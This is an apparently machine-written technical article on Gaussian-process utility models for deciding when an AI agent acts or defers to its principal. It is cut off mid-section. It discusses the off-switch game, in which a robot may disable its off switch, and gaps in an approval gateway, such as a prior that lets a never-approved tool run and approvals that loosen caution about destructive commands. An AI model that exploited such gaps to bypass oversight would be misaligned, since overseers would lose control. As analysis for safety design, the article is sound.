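# Gaussian-process models of a principal's utility: how an agent computes whether to act or defer

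## The decision problem and the mathematics it uses

An agent is a robot or a piece of software that acts for a person, its principal. The principal cannot write down all her preferences, so the agent learns about them from ratings she gives, comparisons she makes between two acts, and proposals she approves or turns down. The agent can use these data to model her utility with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, each of which assigns a value to every possible act. The model gives the agent an estimate of how much she values each act open to it and how far off that estimate may be. From these estimates, the agent can compute when to act on its own judgement and when to ask the principal first.

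### A refund and three options

A customer tells an online shop that a product he bought there is defective and asks for a refund. An employee decides such claims, and a software assistant works for her. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) chose this case in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* because companies already use AI agents heavily in customer service. The employee can immediately grant or decline the refund, or have the customer ship the product back for assessment, which costs 2 euros. How well each act turns out depends on the item's price, whether it is broken and whether the customer is telling the truth. The relevant results are the shop's cash flow and whether the refund meets the conditions of its returns policy.

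The assistant has a different choice to make. It can issue the refund, leave the claim as it stands, or ask the employee. Call the refund x, and call the open claim o, the status quo. (Benavoli and colleagues start from an act that the employee has already picked, such as an immediate refund, and let the assistant recommend something better. The mathematics is the same either way.)

These are the three options in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which models when a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot moves first. It can bypass the human, for instance by disabling its off switch, and carry out the act. It can switch itself off. Or it can announce the act and wait, in which case the human either lets it proceed or presses the switch. The act has a value U to the human, about which the robot is uncertain, and switching off has the value 0. The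 zero is a convention, because only the difference between the act and the status quo affects the choice. U therefore stands for the advantage of x, which is its utility minus the utility of o.

| Agent's option | Payoff if the principal would stop the act | Payoff if she would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | 0 | U |

Suppose the assistant gives a probability of 0.7 to the refund being worth +4 to the employee and 0.3 to its being worth −6. Acting at once then has an expected payoff of 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1, and doing nothing has 0. If the employee always stops a bad refund and always allows a good one, deferring has an expected payoff of 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. If she answers by tossing a coin, deferring has only 0.5, and the assistant would do better to issue the refund without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that, in general, a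 human whose response is unrelated to U gives the robot no reason to wait. Between these two extremes, whether deferring is better depends on the assistant's uncertainty and on how often the employee errs.

The game assumes that the principal behaves, at least roughly, as if she had a utility function, and that she cannot just write that function down and give it to the agent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that the principal and the agent may know different things about the world. An agent that knew her utility function perfectly could still choose a disastrous act because it lacked a fact that she knows.

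### The principles behind the payoffs

All the payoffs in the table belong to the principal, and the agent has no stake of its own. This makes the off-switch game an assistance game, in which the agent tries to maximise a utility function that only the principal knows. Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, sets out three principles for such agents, which he proposed in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*:

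1. The agent's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The agent is at first uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

Russell writes about human preferences in general. With a single principal, the first principle becomes much narrower, so the customer's annoyance at a refusal matters to the assistant only as far as it matters to the employee. Benavoli and colleagues adopt the principles as the field's standard framework but say that this does not mean they endorse the utilitarian outlook behind them.

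The basic off-switch game fits the first two principles well but the third weakly, because the only human behaviour the robot can learn from is the decision about the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation of their model.

### From one number to a function

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the robot a belief about one number, U. In much of their analysis, the belief is a normal distribution whose mean and variance they vary by hand to see how the robot's incentive to defer changes. An assistant in a shop can also learn from past decisions. Suppose it has seen the employee approve a 10-euro refund and turn down a 40-euro one, and now a 12-euro claim comes in. A belief about the 12-euro refund alone doesn't take those decisions into account unless someone separately works out what they imply for it.

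Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, replace the number with a function ν (the Greek letter nu) that gives the principal's utility for every act, and they put a Gaussian-process prior on that function. In a signalling game, a player with private information sends a message to a player without it. The play goes like this:

1. Chance fixes the principal's utility function and the random errors in her choices.
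2. She sends the agent a message, which consists of choices she has made between acts.
3. The agent updates its distribution over ν and decides whether to carry out x, do nothing or defer.
4. If the agent defers, she compares x with o and allows x or stops it.

The payoff is ν(x) if the agent acts and ν(o) if it does nothing. If it defers, the principal chooses between the two by the utility she perceives, but the payoff is the true utility of her choice. For example, the refund might be worth 3 to her and the open claim 2.5. If she undervalues the refund by 0.4 and overvalues the open claim by 0.3, she perceives them as worth 2.6 and 2.8, so she stops the refund and gets 2.5 instead of 3. Subtracting ν(o) from every payoff gives the payoff table of the off-switch game.

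The function lets the agent use evidence about one act to judge similar acts. Monday's approval raises the estimate for Wednesday's refund a lot, because the two claims are nearly alike, but barely changes the estimate for a 300-euro refund. The agent can therefore make a reasonable estimate for a refund that nobody has ever asked the employee about.

The other gain from modelling utility as a function is that the variance for any given act follows from the prior and the data, whereas in the off-switch game the modeller chooses the variance of U. The variance is therefore smaller where the principal has revealed more. The February 2025 paper gives the example of a cook whose liking for a risotto depends on the amount of butter in it, on a scale from 1 to 9. The agent starts from a prior over taste curves and updates on 8 comparisons (a butter level of 6.5 over one of 3.5, and so on), and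 then on 30. After 30, the average curve still differs in shape from the cook's hidden one, but both give the same preferences. Someone still has to choose the prior, so the model still assumes some uncertainty, but data can correct that assumption. Benavoli and colleagues also assume that the principal and the agent both know the prior and the size of her errors, and they concede that the assumption about the prior is unlikely to hold in real applications.

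A neural network that outputs a single best guess for each act could also carry over what it learned from one refund to another. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2024) gives three reasons to prefer a Gaussian process: it has few settings to tune and so works with small datasets, it can fit a perfectly consistent set of preferences exactly, and it provides a measure of uncertainty with every prediction. The agent needs that measure to decide whether to defer. The drawback is computing time, which in the standard method grows with the cube of the number of data points.

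The statistical work predates the safety work. Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, put a Gaussian-process prior on the items' hidden values and learned those values from pairwise comparisons. They assumed normally distributed noise in the comparisons, a model of human choice that dates to Thurstone (1927). Others later refined the computation, and Chau, Gonzalez and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes*, challenged the premise that a single utility function can rank all the items. The off-switch game came from AI safety research, first as a preprint in 2016 and then in conference proceedings in 2017. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon combined the two lines of work in February 2025, and their December paper added the refund example and a fuller treatment of acts that the principal cannot rank.

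### Definitions

A *utility function* for a set of preferences is a function that gives act x a higher number than act y exactly when the principal prefers x to y. If the employee would rather refund than have the product shipped back, and would rather have it shipped back than refuse, the numbers 3, 2 and 1, in that order, represent her preferences. Benavoli and Azzimonti explain that, for a finite set of acts, such a function exists if and only if she never prefers both x to y and y to x, and whenever x is no better than z and z is no better than y, x is no better than y.

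The numbers 100, 2 and 1 represent the same ranking as 3, 2 and 1, so Benavoli and Azzimonti treat utilities as ordinal, meaning that only their order matters. But an agent that computes expected payoffs also needs their scale. With utilities of 3, 2 and 1, an even chance of the best or the worst act has an expected utility of 2, the same as the middle act. With 100, 2 and 1, that chance is worth 50.5, while the middle act is still worth 2. The agent must get the scale either from numerical ratings or from its assumptions about the prior and the noise.

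The utility of an act accounts for the principal's own doubts about the facts. If the employee thinks a claim is 90% likely to be honest, and values a refund at 5 when the claim is honest and at −15 when it is not, the refund is worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 15 = 3 to her. The agent is uncertain about this overall value. Benavoli and colleagues let the agent learn the utility of the whole act directly and do not require it to split into beliefs and values.

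A *prior* is the probability distribution the agent starts with, and the *posterior* is its distribution after taking account of the data. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the prior times the *likelihood*, which is the probability of the data under each possibility. Suppose the assistant thinks the employee is equally likely to be lenient or strict, and that a lenient employee would approve a given refund with probability 0.9 and a strict one with probability 0.3. If she approves it, the probability that she is lenient rises from 0.5 to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75.

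The *standard normal density* φ(z) = e^(−z²/2) / √(2π) is the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Its height is 0.399 at z = 0 and 0.242 at z = 1. The *cumulative distribution function* Φ(z) is the area under that curve to the left of z, so Φ(0) = 0.5 and Φ(1) = 0.841. If a refund's advantage over the status quo is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, the probability that the refund is better is Φ(1/2) = 0.69.

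Rasmussen and Williams (2006, chapter *Regression*) define a *Gaussian process* as a collection of random variables, any finite number of which are jointly normal. Here, each act's utility is one of the random variables. The utilities of a 12-euro, a 20-euro and a 30-euro refund are then jointly normal, and adding a 50-euro refund to the list does not change their joint distribution. The mean of each act's utility and the covariance between the utilities of each pair of acts determine the whole process.

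The *kernel* k(x, x′) gives the prior covariance between the utilities of acts x and x′. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel, v · exp(−d² / 2ℓ²), where d is the distance between the two acts and v is the kernel variance (the prior variance of the utility of a single act). The length-scale ℓ is roughly how far apart two acts must be before the agent can infer little about one from evidence about the other. For refunds that differ only in amount, with v = 1 and ℓ = 5 euros, the covariance between a 10-euro and a 12-euro refund is exp(−4/50) ≈ 0.92, and between a 10-euro and a 20-euro refund it is exp(−100/50) ≈ 0.14.

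*Conditioning* a joint normal distribution means working out the distribution of some of its variables once the values of others are known. Take two utilities with prior mean 0, variance v and covariance c. If the agent learns that the first equals y, the second still has a normal distribution, with mean (c/v) · y and variance v − c²/v. Suppose the assistant learns, without any noise, that a 10-euro refund has utility 1:

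| Refund | Prior covariance with the 10-euro refund | Mean afterwards | Variance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 euros | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.15 |
| 20 euros | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| 30 euros | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 1.00 |

The estimate for the 12-euro refund is now almost equal to the known value and has lost most of its variance, while the estimate and variance for the 30-euro refund have not changed. Because the new variance does not depend on y, a surprising answer leaves the agent exactly as confident as an expected one would, although it shifts the agent's estimates further.

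For a single decision, the utility function again reduces to one number, the advantage U = ν(x) − ν(o) of the act x over the status quo o. Because the two utilities are jointly normal, their difference is also normal. Its mean m is the mean of ν(x) minus the mean of ν(o), and its variance s² is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance. Suppose the refund has a mean utility of 1.5 and leaving the claim open has a mean of 0.5, with variances of 1 each and a covariance of 0.6. Then m = 1 and s² = 0.8, and the refund is better than leaving the claim open with probability Φ(1/√0.8) = 0.87. This is the kind of normal belief about U that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed, but here the agent has computed the mean and variance from a prior and the principal's answers.

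## Choosing the prior: mean, kernel and noise level

Before the principal has answered anything, the mean m and variance s² of the advantage depend only on the prior. The agent's designer must choose a mean function, a kernel and a noise level, and each choice is an assumption about the principal. The formulas of Benavoli and colleagues work with any mean function and kernel, but their simulations use a mean of zero and a squared-exponential kernel.

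### The mean: what the agent assumes about an unfamiliar act

The prior mean μ₀(x) is the agent's estimate of ν(x) when it has no evidence about x or anything like it. If the mean is the same for every act, it cancels out of the advantage, so the agent starts with m = 0.

A mean that is higher for new acts than for the status quo favours acting. Suppose the builder's choices give m = 1 and s = 1 for a kind of refund the assistant has never seen. The assistant then assigns probability Φ(1) = 0.84 to the refund being better than leaving the claim open. With m = 3 that probability is 0.999, and the assistant expects to gain almost nothing by asking. All of this confidence comes from the builder's choices, because the employee has not yet given any feedback. A mean well below the status quo makes the assistant leave unfamiliar claims open, also without asking. The assistant expects to gain the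 most from asking when m is near zero.

*Progressive Autonomy as Preference Learning* (Ou, 2026) relies on the prior mean for safety. It describes a gateway between a software agent and tools such as file writing or database commands. For each proposed tool call, the gateway predicts the probability that a human supervisor would approve. It allows the call if the probability is above an upper threshold, blocks it if the probability is below a lower one, and otherwise asks the supervisor. A tool with no history gets the prior mean, which Ou says leads the gateway to ask, but whether it does depends on the prior mean μ₀, the kernel variance v and the thresholds. The predicted probability for a new tool is about Φ(μ₀/√(1 + v)). With μ₀ = 0 it is 0.5, and the gateway asks. With μ₀ = 2 and v = 1 it is 0.92, so a gateway with an upper threshold of 0.9 would run a tool that nobody has ever approved.

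The mean can also vary with the features of the act. In *GaSPing for Utility*, Gu, Bhattacharjya and Subramanian (2020) estimate utility functions from a few questions and write the mean as a weighted sum of chosen functions, such as a straight line or a power of the amount. The choice of mean matters most far from the data, where the estimate returns to the mean. Suppose the employee has decided many refunds up to 50 euros, and the line 3 − 0.05 × amount fits her decisions. For a 2,000-euro claim, the assistant's estimate returns to its starting value with a constant mean but is −97 with the line. If the fitted line had sloped upwards, the assistant would have been just as confident that the large refund had high utility.

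A wrong mean does much less harm within the range of the data. Gu and colleagues simulated people whose utility was a power of the amount, with exponents of 0.7, 1.5 and 2.5, and deliberately gave their model a wrong mean, with an exponent of 0.5. With seven answers, the model's mean squared error was at least 50 times smaller than that of a fitted exponential curve. They tested on amounts from the same interval as the answers, so the result is not evidence that the model would be accurate for the 2,000-euro claim.

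### The kernel variance: how much could be at stake

The kernel variance v sets how good or bad the agent thinks a single act could be. With a mean of 0 and v = 4, the agent is 95% sure that the utility of an unfamiliar act lies between −3.9 and 3.9. It gives a utility below −10 a probability of about 1 in 3.5 million, because the tails of a normal distribution are thin. If some acts could be disasters for the principal, a small v makes the agent almost certain in advance that they are not.

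Most common kernels give every act the same variance v. A shop that uses one of them assumes that the employee's feelings about a 3,000-euro refund are no harder to guess than those about a 10-euro one. The builder can change this by letting v depend on the kind of act.

The builder also chooses the unit of v when the agent learns only from comparisons. If the principal's utilities and her choice noise σ both double, she makes every choice with the same probability as before, so comparisons reveal only the ratio of v to σ. Ou fixes the noise at 1, so the gateway measures v in units of the supervisor's choice noise.

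### Why the variance of a difference matters

A large kernel variance does not by itself make a decision uncertain. What counts is the variance of the advantage:

s² = K(x,x) + K(o,o) − 2K(x,o)

Here K is the agent's current covariance, which is the kernel before any data and the posterior covariance afterwards. The last term removes the uncertainty that x and o share. If the two acts' utilities each have variance v and their correlation is ρ, then s² = 2v(1 − ρ).

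Suppose v = 100, and the assistant is deciding whether to send the customer a note saying that the shop has received his claim. The claim stays open either way. The assistant may have little idea how much the employee minds an open claim from this customer, but the note hardly affects how much the employee minds, so a correlation of 0.999 is reasonable and s² = 0.2. For the refund, the correlation might be 0.5, which gives s² = 100. In another shop, with v = 1 and a refund uncorrelated with the open claim, s² = 2. The relevant uncertainty is therefore a tenth as large for the note as for that refund, though the note's kernel variance is a hundred times larger.

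For the same reason, adding a constant to the whole kernel changes nothing. It makes the agent more uncertain about how well off the principal is in general, but that uncertainty cancels when she compares two acts.

*Experiential Preference Elicitation for Autonomous Heating and Cooling Systems* (Perrault and Boutilier, 2019) uses the same identity in matrix form. The agent runs a home's heating and cooling and asks the resident to quantify the difference between two options, for example by saying how much money she would have to save to accept a house one degree warmer for an hour. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the utilities and B is the matrix that takes the difference between the two utilities in each question, the answers have covariance BΣBᵀ before noise, and the agent can update its beliefs about the utilities exactly.

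Ou's gateway has no separate status quo. Its function f is measured against a fixed reference point, the supervisor's threshold for approval, so s² before any data is v. This is simpler, but without the cancellation, a harmless tool call that changes almost nothing starts with as much uncertainty as a destructive one, unless the builder gives it a different mean or variance.

### Length-scale and smoothness: how far evidence reaches

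The length-scale ℓ is an assumption about how finely the principal distinguishes between refund amounts. Under the squared-exponential kernel, the correlation between the utilities of a 10-euro and a 40-euro refund is practically zero if ℓ is 5 euros. It rises to 0.84 if ℓ is 50 euros, so approval of the small refund is then strong evidence that the principal would approve the large one.

The distance between two acts depends on how the builder describes them. Benavoli and colleagues propose encoding written descriptions of outcomes and circumstances as vectors of numbers. If the encoding leaves out something the employee cares about, two acts that differ only in that respect get the same vector, and the model assigns them the same utility whatever the length-scale.

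Kernels also differ in how smooth they make her modelled utility. The table gives the variance of the difference in utility between two acts at distance d, with v = 1 and ℓ = 1. For the Wiener process, x and x′ are amounts above zero, and the variance grows by 1 per unit.

| Kernel | Covariance | Smoothness of the utility curve | s² at d = 0.1 | s² at d = 1 | s² at d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
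| Squared-exponential | exp(−d²/2) | derivatives of every order | 0.010 | 0.79 | 2.0 |
| Matérn-5/2 | (1 + √5d + 5d²/3) exp(−√5d) | two derivatives | 0.016 | 0.95 | 2.0 |
| Exponential | exp(−d) | continuous, no derivative | 0.19 | 1.26 | 2.0 |
| Wiener process | min(x, x′) | continuous, no derivative | 0.10 | 1.0 | 10 |

At a distance of 0.1, the exponential kernel leaves 19 times as much variance as the squared-exponential. An agent with the squared-exponential kernel, which is smoother, would treat the two acts as nearly interchangeable. The Wiener process, unlike the others, has a variance that keeps growing at long distances. If a refund of zero is the status quo, uncertainty about a refund rises with its size, which suits a shop quite well.

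Decision analysts already use the Wiener process widely, though few would call it a prior. They often ask a person for her utility at a few amounts and join the answers with straight lines. Gu and colleagues point out that these lines are exactly the posterior mean of a Wiener process. Between neighbouring assessed amounts a and b, the estimate at t is a weighted average of those two answers, unaffected by her answers about other amounts, and its variance is (b − t)(t − a)/(b − a). If the employee gives a 10-euro refund a utility of 3 and a 20-euro refund a utility of 1, the estimate for 14 euros is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2, and the variance is 6 × 4/10 = 2.4.

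The equivalence means that an analyst who draws straight lines assumes the slope of the person's utility can change abruptly anywhere. Gu and colleagues object that her attitude to risk depends on the first and second derivatives of her utility function, and a Wiener process has neither. In their example, a wavy curve known at 12 evenly spaced points, the Wiener process's 95% intervals were much too narrow. The Wiener process also works for only one feature at a time.

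The recommended kernel is Matérn-5/2. In simulations with seven answers, its error was 9 to 76 times smaller than that of linear interpolation, but the simulated utilities were smooth curves, as the kernel assumes. With answers about gambles from 48 real people, its error was only about 8% smaller for losses and 10% smaller for gains. The kernel therefore seems to matter less for one-dimensional money questions than it did in the simulations.

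There are options in between, such as the integrated Wiener process. *Probabilistic Line Searches for Stochastic Optimization* (2015) uses this process for a numerical method unrelated to preferences. The posterior mean is a smooth curve made of cubic pieces. The process does not assume that higher derivatives exist, so it handles irregular functions better than the squared-exponential kernel does.

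None of these kernels accounts for a sudden jump in utility. Suppose the shop accepts returns for 30 days. With a squared-exponential kernel over days since purchase and a length-scale of 10 days, the correlation between day 30 and day 31 is 0.995, so an approval on day 30 counts almost fully as evidence about a claim on day 31, which breaks the policy. A rougher kernel helps only a little. Adding a feature for whether the claim is within the policy works better.

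### Product kernels for acts with several features

A single distance makes little sense when there are several features. Gu and colleagues give the example of a car's price and its comfort, which have different scales. The usual solution is a product kernel, which multiplies together one factor for each feature, each with its own length-scale. They used one to predict the average ratings that 22 students gave to 20 courses from each course's interest, teaching quality and average grade. The mean squared error on held-out courses was 0.0017, compared with 0.0056 for the better of two fits of an existing parametric model.

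Ou's gateway multiplies three factors:

k = k_tool × k_context × k_time

The tool factor compares two calls by whether they use the same tool, have similar arguments and are equally reversible. The context factor compares the repository, file type and kind of task. The time factor is exp(−Δ/λ), where Δ is the time between two decisions and λ sets how quickly old decisions lose influence.

Two calls have a high correlation only if all three factors are high. Ou's first example is a supervisor who approves write_file for the folder /workspace/src/. A write_file call for /workspace/test/ uses the same tool in a similar context, so the approval counts for that folder too. If the tool factor is 1, the context factor is 0.8 and the decision is recent, the correlation is 0.8. After a time λ, it falls to 0.8 × 0.368 ≈ 0.29.

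In the other example, the supervisor denies an execute_sql call with a DROP argument, which deletes a database table. The denial also makes the gateway more cautious about TRUNCATE, which empties a table, so she doesn't have to deny every destructive command separately. But covariance is symmetric, so if she approves a TRUNCATE on a scratch database, the estimate for DROP rises too, and only the context factor keeps that increase from spreading to the production database. The builder cannot choose a kernel that makes denials generalize further than approvals.

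The time factor lets the gateway follow a supervisor who becomes more relaxed as a project goes on, but it also weakens the effect of her old denials. After 3λ, a denial has only 5% of its original correlation with the same call. The estimate drifts back towards the prior mean, which is another reason to choose a mean that leads the gateway to ask.

### Rating noise and choice noise

The principal makes errors when she rates acts and when she chooses between them, and the model needs a separate number for each.

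Each rating she reports is y = ν(x) + ε, where the rating noise ε is normal with variance η². The agent adds η² to the diagonal of the covariance matrix of the ratings. If η is 0, the estimate passes through every rating. Gu and colleagues consider this right for someone who answers every question from one consistent utility function, and add noise for anyone else.

Choice noise is the error in the utilities she perceives when she compares two options. If each perceived utility has an independent normal error with standard deviation σ, she chooses x over o with probability Φ((ν(x) − ν(o))/(√2σ)). When x is better by 1, she chooses it 92% of the time if σ = 0.5, but only 64% of the time if σ = 2. (Benavoli and colleagues left out the √2 here in their February paper and put it in the December one, so the same σ stands for different error rates in the two.)

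Rating noise only slows the agent's learning. Choice noise also affects what happens after the agent defers, because the principal may stop a good act or allow a bad one. For example, an employee might rate sample refunds carefully but approve real ones in a rush. If the agent used the low noise level from her ratings to model her approvals too, it would trust those approvals too much.

Similarity between x and o reduces s² but not the choice noise, because the employee's errors about the two options are independent. The total spread is τ = √(s² + 2σ²). For the note to the customer, s² was 0.2, so with σ = 1, τ² is 2.2. The agent's uncertainty makes up only 9% of τ², so the employee's verdict on the note would mostly reflect her errors.

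Using a single noise level for every question is a simplification. Perrault and Boutilier assume that a resident can compare two summer temperatures more accurately in summer than in winter. Their noise model has a fixed part and a part that grows with the distance between the two states and with their distance from anything she has experienced lately. With ratings, this only requires replacing the equal noise terms on the diagonal with different ones.

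### Where the settings come from

The builder can ask the principal to compare a sure outcome with a gamble between a better and a worse one, as analysts commonly do. Her answers put the three utilities on the same scale, and their range suggests a value for v. Asking her to rate the same act twice, far enough apart that she has forgotten her first answer, gives the rating noise, because the variance of the difference between the two answers is 2η². Gu and colleagues warn that people tend to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, so an analyst who takes the gambles' stated probabilities at face value will compute biased utilities.

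Other people's decisions are a second source for the prior. Ou suggests using R-Judge, a public collection of agent interactions that people have labelled safe or unsafe, to set the prior mean and the tool and context factors. R-Judge cannot supply λ, because no public dataset follows one supervisor as her tolerance changes. Gu and colleagues are wary of using other people's preferences at all, arguing that past data are a better guide to probabilities than other people's choices are to one person's utilities, especially when the stakes are high.

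A third method, maximum marginal likelihood, uses the principal's own answers. For each combination of settings, the agent computes the probability of the answers, averaged over all the utility functions the prior allows, and keeps the combination that makes it largest. For n ratings y with a prior mean of zero and C = K + η²I, the logarithm of that probability is

−½ yᵀC⁻¹y − ½ log det C − (n/2) log 2π

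The first term rewards settings that fit the ratings, and the second penalises settings that could have fitted almost anything.

Maximum likelihood can go badly wrong with few answers. Suppose the employee gives noiseless ratings of two different refunds, with v = 1. If she rates both +1, the likelihood grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1, so the fitted length-scale is infinite and the agent concludes that she values all refunds alike. If she rates one +1 and the other −1, the likelihood is highest at a correlation of 0, and the agent concludes that her rating of one refund gives no information about her rating of any other. Gu and colleagues avoid maximum likelihood because of this kind of instability. They also put a prior on the length-scales and choose the values with the highest posterior density.

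The agent can also average over settings instead of choosing one. Suppose a short and a long length-scale are equally plausible. The short one gives m = −0.5 and s² = 2, and the long one gives m = 1 and s² = 0.2. The resulting mixture has mean 0.25 and variance 1.66, which is the average of the two variances (1.1) plus 0.56 for the difference between the means. This mixture isn't normal, so the agent should compute the payoff of each option under each setting and average the payoffs. Gu and colleagues average over the kernel variance and the weights in the mean but keep a single estimate of each length-scale. Their predictions then follow a t-distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution. With seven answers and two weights, a 95% interval extends 2.57 standard errors either side of the estimate, compared with 1.96 for a normal distribution.

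Some builders simply choose a value for the length-scale. Perrault and Boutilier, for example, used 0.1 throughout their experiments. This is defensible in a simulation, but a wrong value can make a deployed agent confident where it should not be.

### Could a prior favour deferring?

In the February paper, Benavoli and colleagues ask whether knowledge of human utility could help design priors that inherently favour deferring, especially for high-stakes applications, but they leave the question to future work. Such a prior would make the agent less useful, since the principal hires an assistant so that she has fewer decisions to make.

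Raising the kernel variance v makes an agent value deferring more at first, but can have the opposite effect after the principal's first answer. If m = 0 and the principal never errs, deferring is initially worth about 0.4s more than either alternative, so a prior with ten times the spread makes this extra value ten times as large. The reversal can occur when an agent models the advantage directly, with a prior mean of 0 and a rating noise of η = 1, and the principal rates an act at +2. With v = 1, the agent then gives a probability of 0.92 to the act being an improvement. With v = 100, it gives 0.98 and has less reason to ask, because a vaguer prior gives a single rating more weight.

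A shorter length-scale keeps the agent uncertain for longer and makes more work for the employee. With ℓ = 1 instead of 5, an exact rating of a 10-euro refund leaves the variance for a 12-euro refund at 0.98 rather than 0.15, so the employee has to decide the second claim as if she had never seen the first.

Restricting the caution to acts that could do serious harm means the employee answers extra questions only about those acts. The builder can give irreversible acts a mean equal to that of the status quo, a low correlation with it and a short length-scale, and leave the prior for small refunds unchanged. But the builder has to know in advance which acts could do serious harm, and that depends partly on the employee's utility.

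In the December paper, Benavoli and colleagues build in a rule that obeying a shutdown command outranks any task, so they do not rely on the prior for these commands. The agent learns only the principal's preferences about the tasks.

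## Computing the posterior from ratings, comparisons and approvals

The employee can rate a refund, choose between two refunds, or allow or stop one that the assistant proposes. Each kind of answer has its own likelihood. If the errors in the ratings are normal, the posterior is exactly normal. Choices and approvals produce a posterior that isn't normal, so most implementations approximate it.

### Ratings

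Let X be the list of acts she has rated, y the list of her ratings, and r = η² the variance of her rating errors. For any acts x and x′, the posterior mean and covariance are

m(x) = μ₀(x) + K(x,X) (K(X,X) + rI)⁻¹ (y − μ₀(X))

K′(x,x′) = K(x,x′) − K(x,X) (K(X,X) + rI)⁻¹ K(X,x′)

where I is the identity matrix. Benavoli and Azzimonti give the same formulas for a prior mean of zero.

y − μ₀(X) is the difference between each rating and what the agent expected. K(x,X) is a row of prior covariances between x and the rated acts, so ratings of similar acts count most. K(X,X) + rI is the covariance matrix of the ratings, including her errors. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to noisy ratings and to ratings that largely repeat one another.

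Act A is a 10-euro refund and act B is a 15-euro refund. The length-scale is 5 euros, so the two acts are one length-scale apart. To keep the arithmetic short, we put the Gaussian process directly on the advantage, so 0 means the act is as good as leaving the claim open. (This ignores that the status quo has an advantage of exactly 0 over itself, which would matter for acts very similar to it.) The prior mean is 0, the kernel is squared-exponential with v = 1, and r = 0.25. We measure distances in length-scales, so ℓ = 1.

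The employee rates A at 1. With one rating, the matrix K(X,X) + rI is the number 1.25. The mean for A is 1/1.25 = 0.80, and its variance is 1 − 1/1.25 = 0.20. The prior covariance between A and B is exp(−½) = 0.607, so B has mean 0.607/1.25 = 0.49 and variance 1 − 0.607²/1.25 = 0.71. The assistant's probability that A is better than leaving the claim open is now Φ(0.80/√0.20) = 0.96, and its corresponding probability for B is 0.72.

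The same rating leads to quite different posteriors under other settings:

| v | r | Mean for A | Variance for A | Mean for B | Variance for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 2.62 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.82 |

With a larger kernel variance, the assistant gives the rating more weight but is much less certain about B. More noise pulls both estimates towards zero. When v = r, the means are 0.50 and 0.30 whether both settings are 0.25 or both are 1, because the means depend only on the ratio of v to r. The variances also depend on the size of v and r, so an agent built with the right ratio but the wrong size will have good estimates and the wrong amount of confidence in them.

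The inverse matrix accounts for overlap between ratings. Suppose the employee also rates B at 1. The formula then gives an estimate of 0.87 for A, because the two refunds are similar and the second rating partly repeats the first. Adding the effects of the two ratings would give 0.80 + 0.49 = 1.29, which is higher than either rating.

As with noiseless ratings, the variances do not depend on the rating's value, and would still be 0.20 and 0.71 if the employee had rated A at −1 or at 5. The agent can therefore compute how much a rating will reduce its uncertainty before asking for it. But its uncertainty also falls by the same amount after a rating that is nearly impossible under its model. Before the employee answers, the assistant expects a rating with mean 0 and standard deviation √1.25 ≈ 1.12, so a rating at least as far from 0 as 5 should occur less than once in 100,000 times. Such a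 rating is strong evidence that v or r is too small. Unless the assistant re-estimates those settings, it moves its estimate for A to 4 and is as confident in it as it would be after any other rating.

If the employee rates one act n times with independent errors, the variance of that act falls to vr/(nv + r), because precisions (reciprocals of variances) add. The prior contributes 1/v and each rating contributes 1/r. For A, the variance is 0.20 after one rating, 0.11 after two and 0.02 after ten. Repeated ratings of A do little to reduce the variance of B, which would not fall below 1 − 0.607² = 0.63 even if the employee rated A infinitely often.

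### Comparisons

An employee who cannot put a number on a refund may know which of two refunds she prefers. If she never errs, the likelihood of her choosing z over x is 1 when ν(z) > ν(x) and 0 otherwise. The agent computes the posterior by removing every utility function that contradicts one of her answers and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. Benavoli and Azzimonti write each comparison as a row of a matrix W, with 1 in the column of the act she chose, −1 in the column of the other act and zeros elsewhere. The posterior for the utilities u of the compared acts is then the normal prior truncated to the region where every entry of Wu is positive.

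The risotto example from Benavoli and colleagues' February paper uses this likelihood. In her first eight answers, the cook prefers a butter level of 6.5 to 3.5, 7 to 5, 6.5 to 5.5, 3.5 to 8.5, 1 to 9, 7 to 1.5, 4.5 to 7.5, and 3.5 to 4. These answers involve 12 levels, which form 66 pairs. They settle eight pairs directly and two more by transitivity, since 6.5 beats 3.5, which beats 8.5 and 4. The agent relies on the kernel for the other 56. The answers also rule out any taste curve with a single peak. The cook prefers 3.5 to 4 but likes 6.5 better than both, so her curve must dip near 4 and rise again. The Gaussian process can fit this dip even though nobody specified the number of peaks.

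Benavoli and Azzimonti give a similar example about room temperature. After a person had made 19 comparisons between temperatures from 10 to 25 degrees, it was unclear from the posterior whether she prefers 20 degrees to 18. After 40 comparisons, the probability that she does was close to 1, although she had never compared those two temperatures.

If the employee contradicts herself even once, the error-free likelihood gives no posterior. Suppose she chooses the 10-euro refund over the 15-euro one on Monday and the reverse on Friday. No utility function fits both answers, so truncation rules out every function.

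The probit likelihood allows for such errors. It is the formula for choice noise, applied to any two acts z and x:

Φ((ν(z) − ν(x)) / (√2σ))

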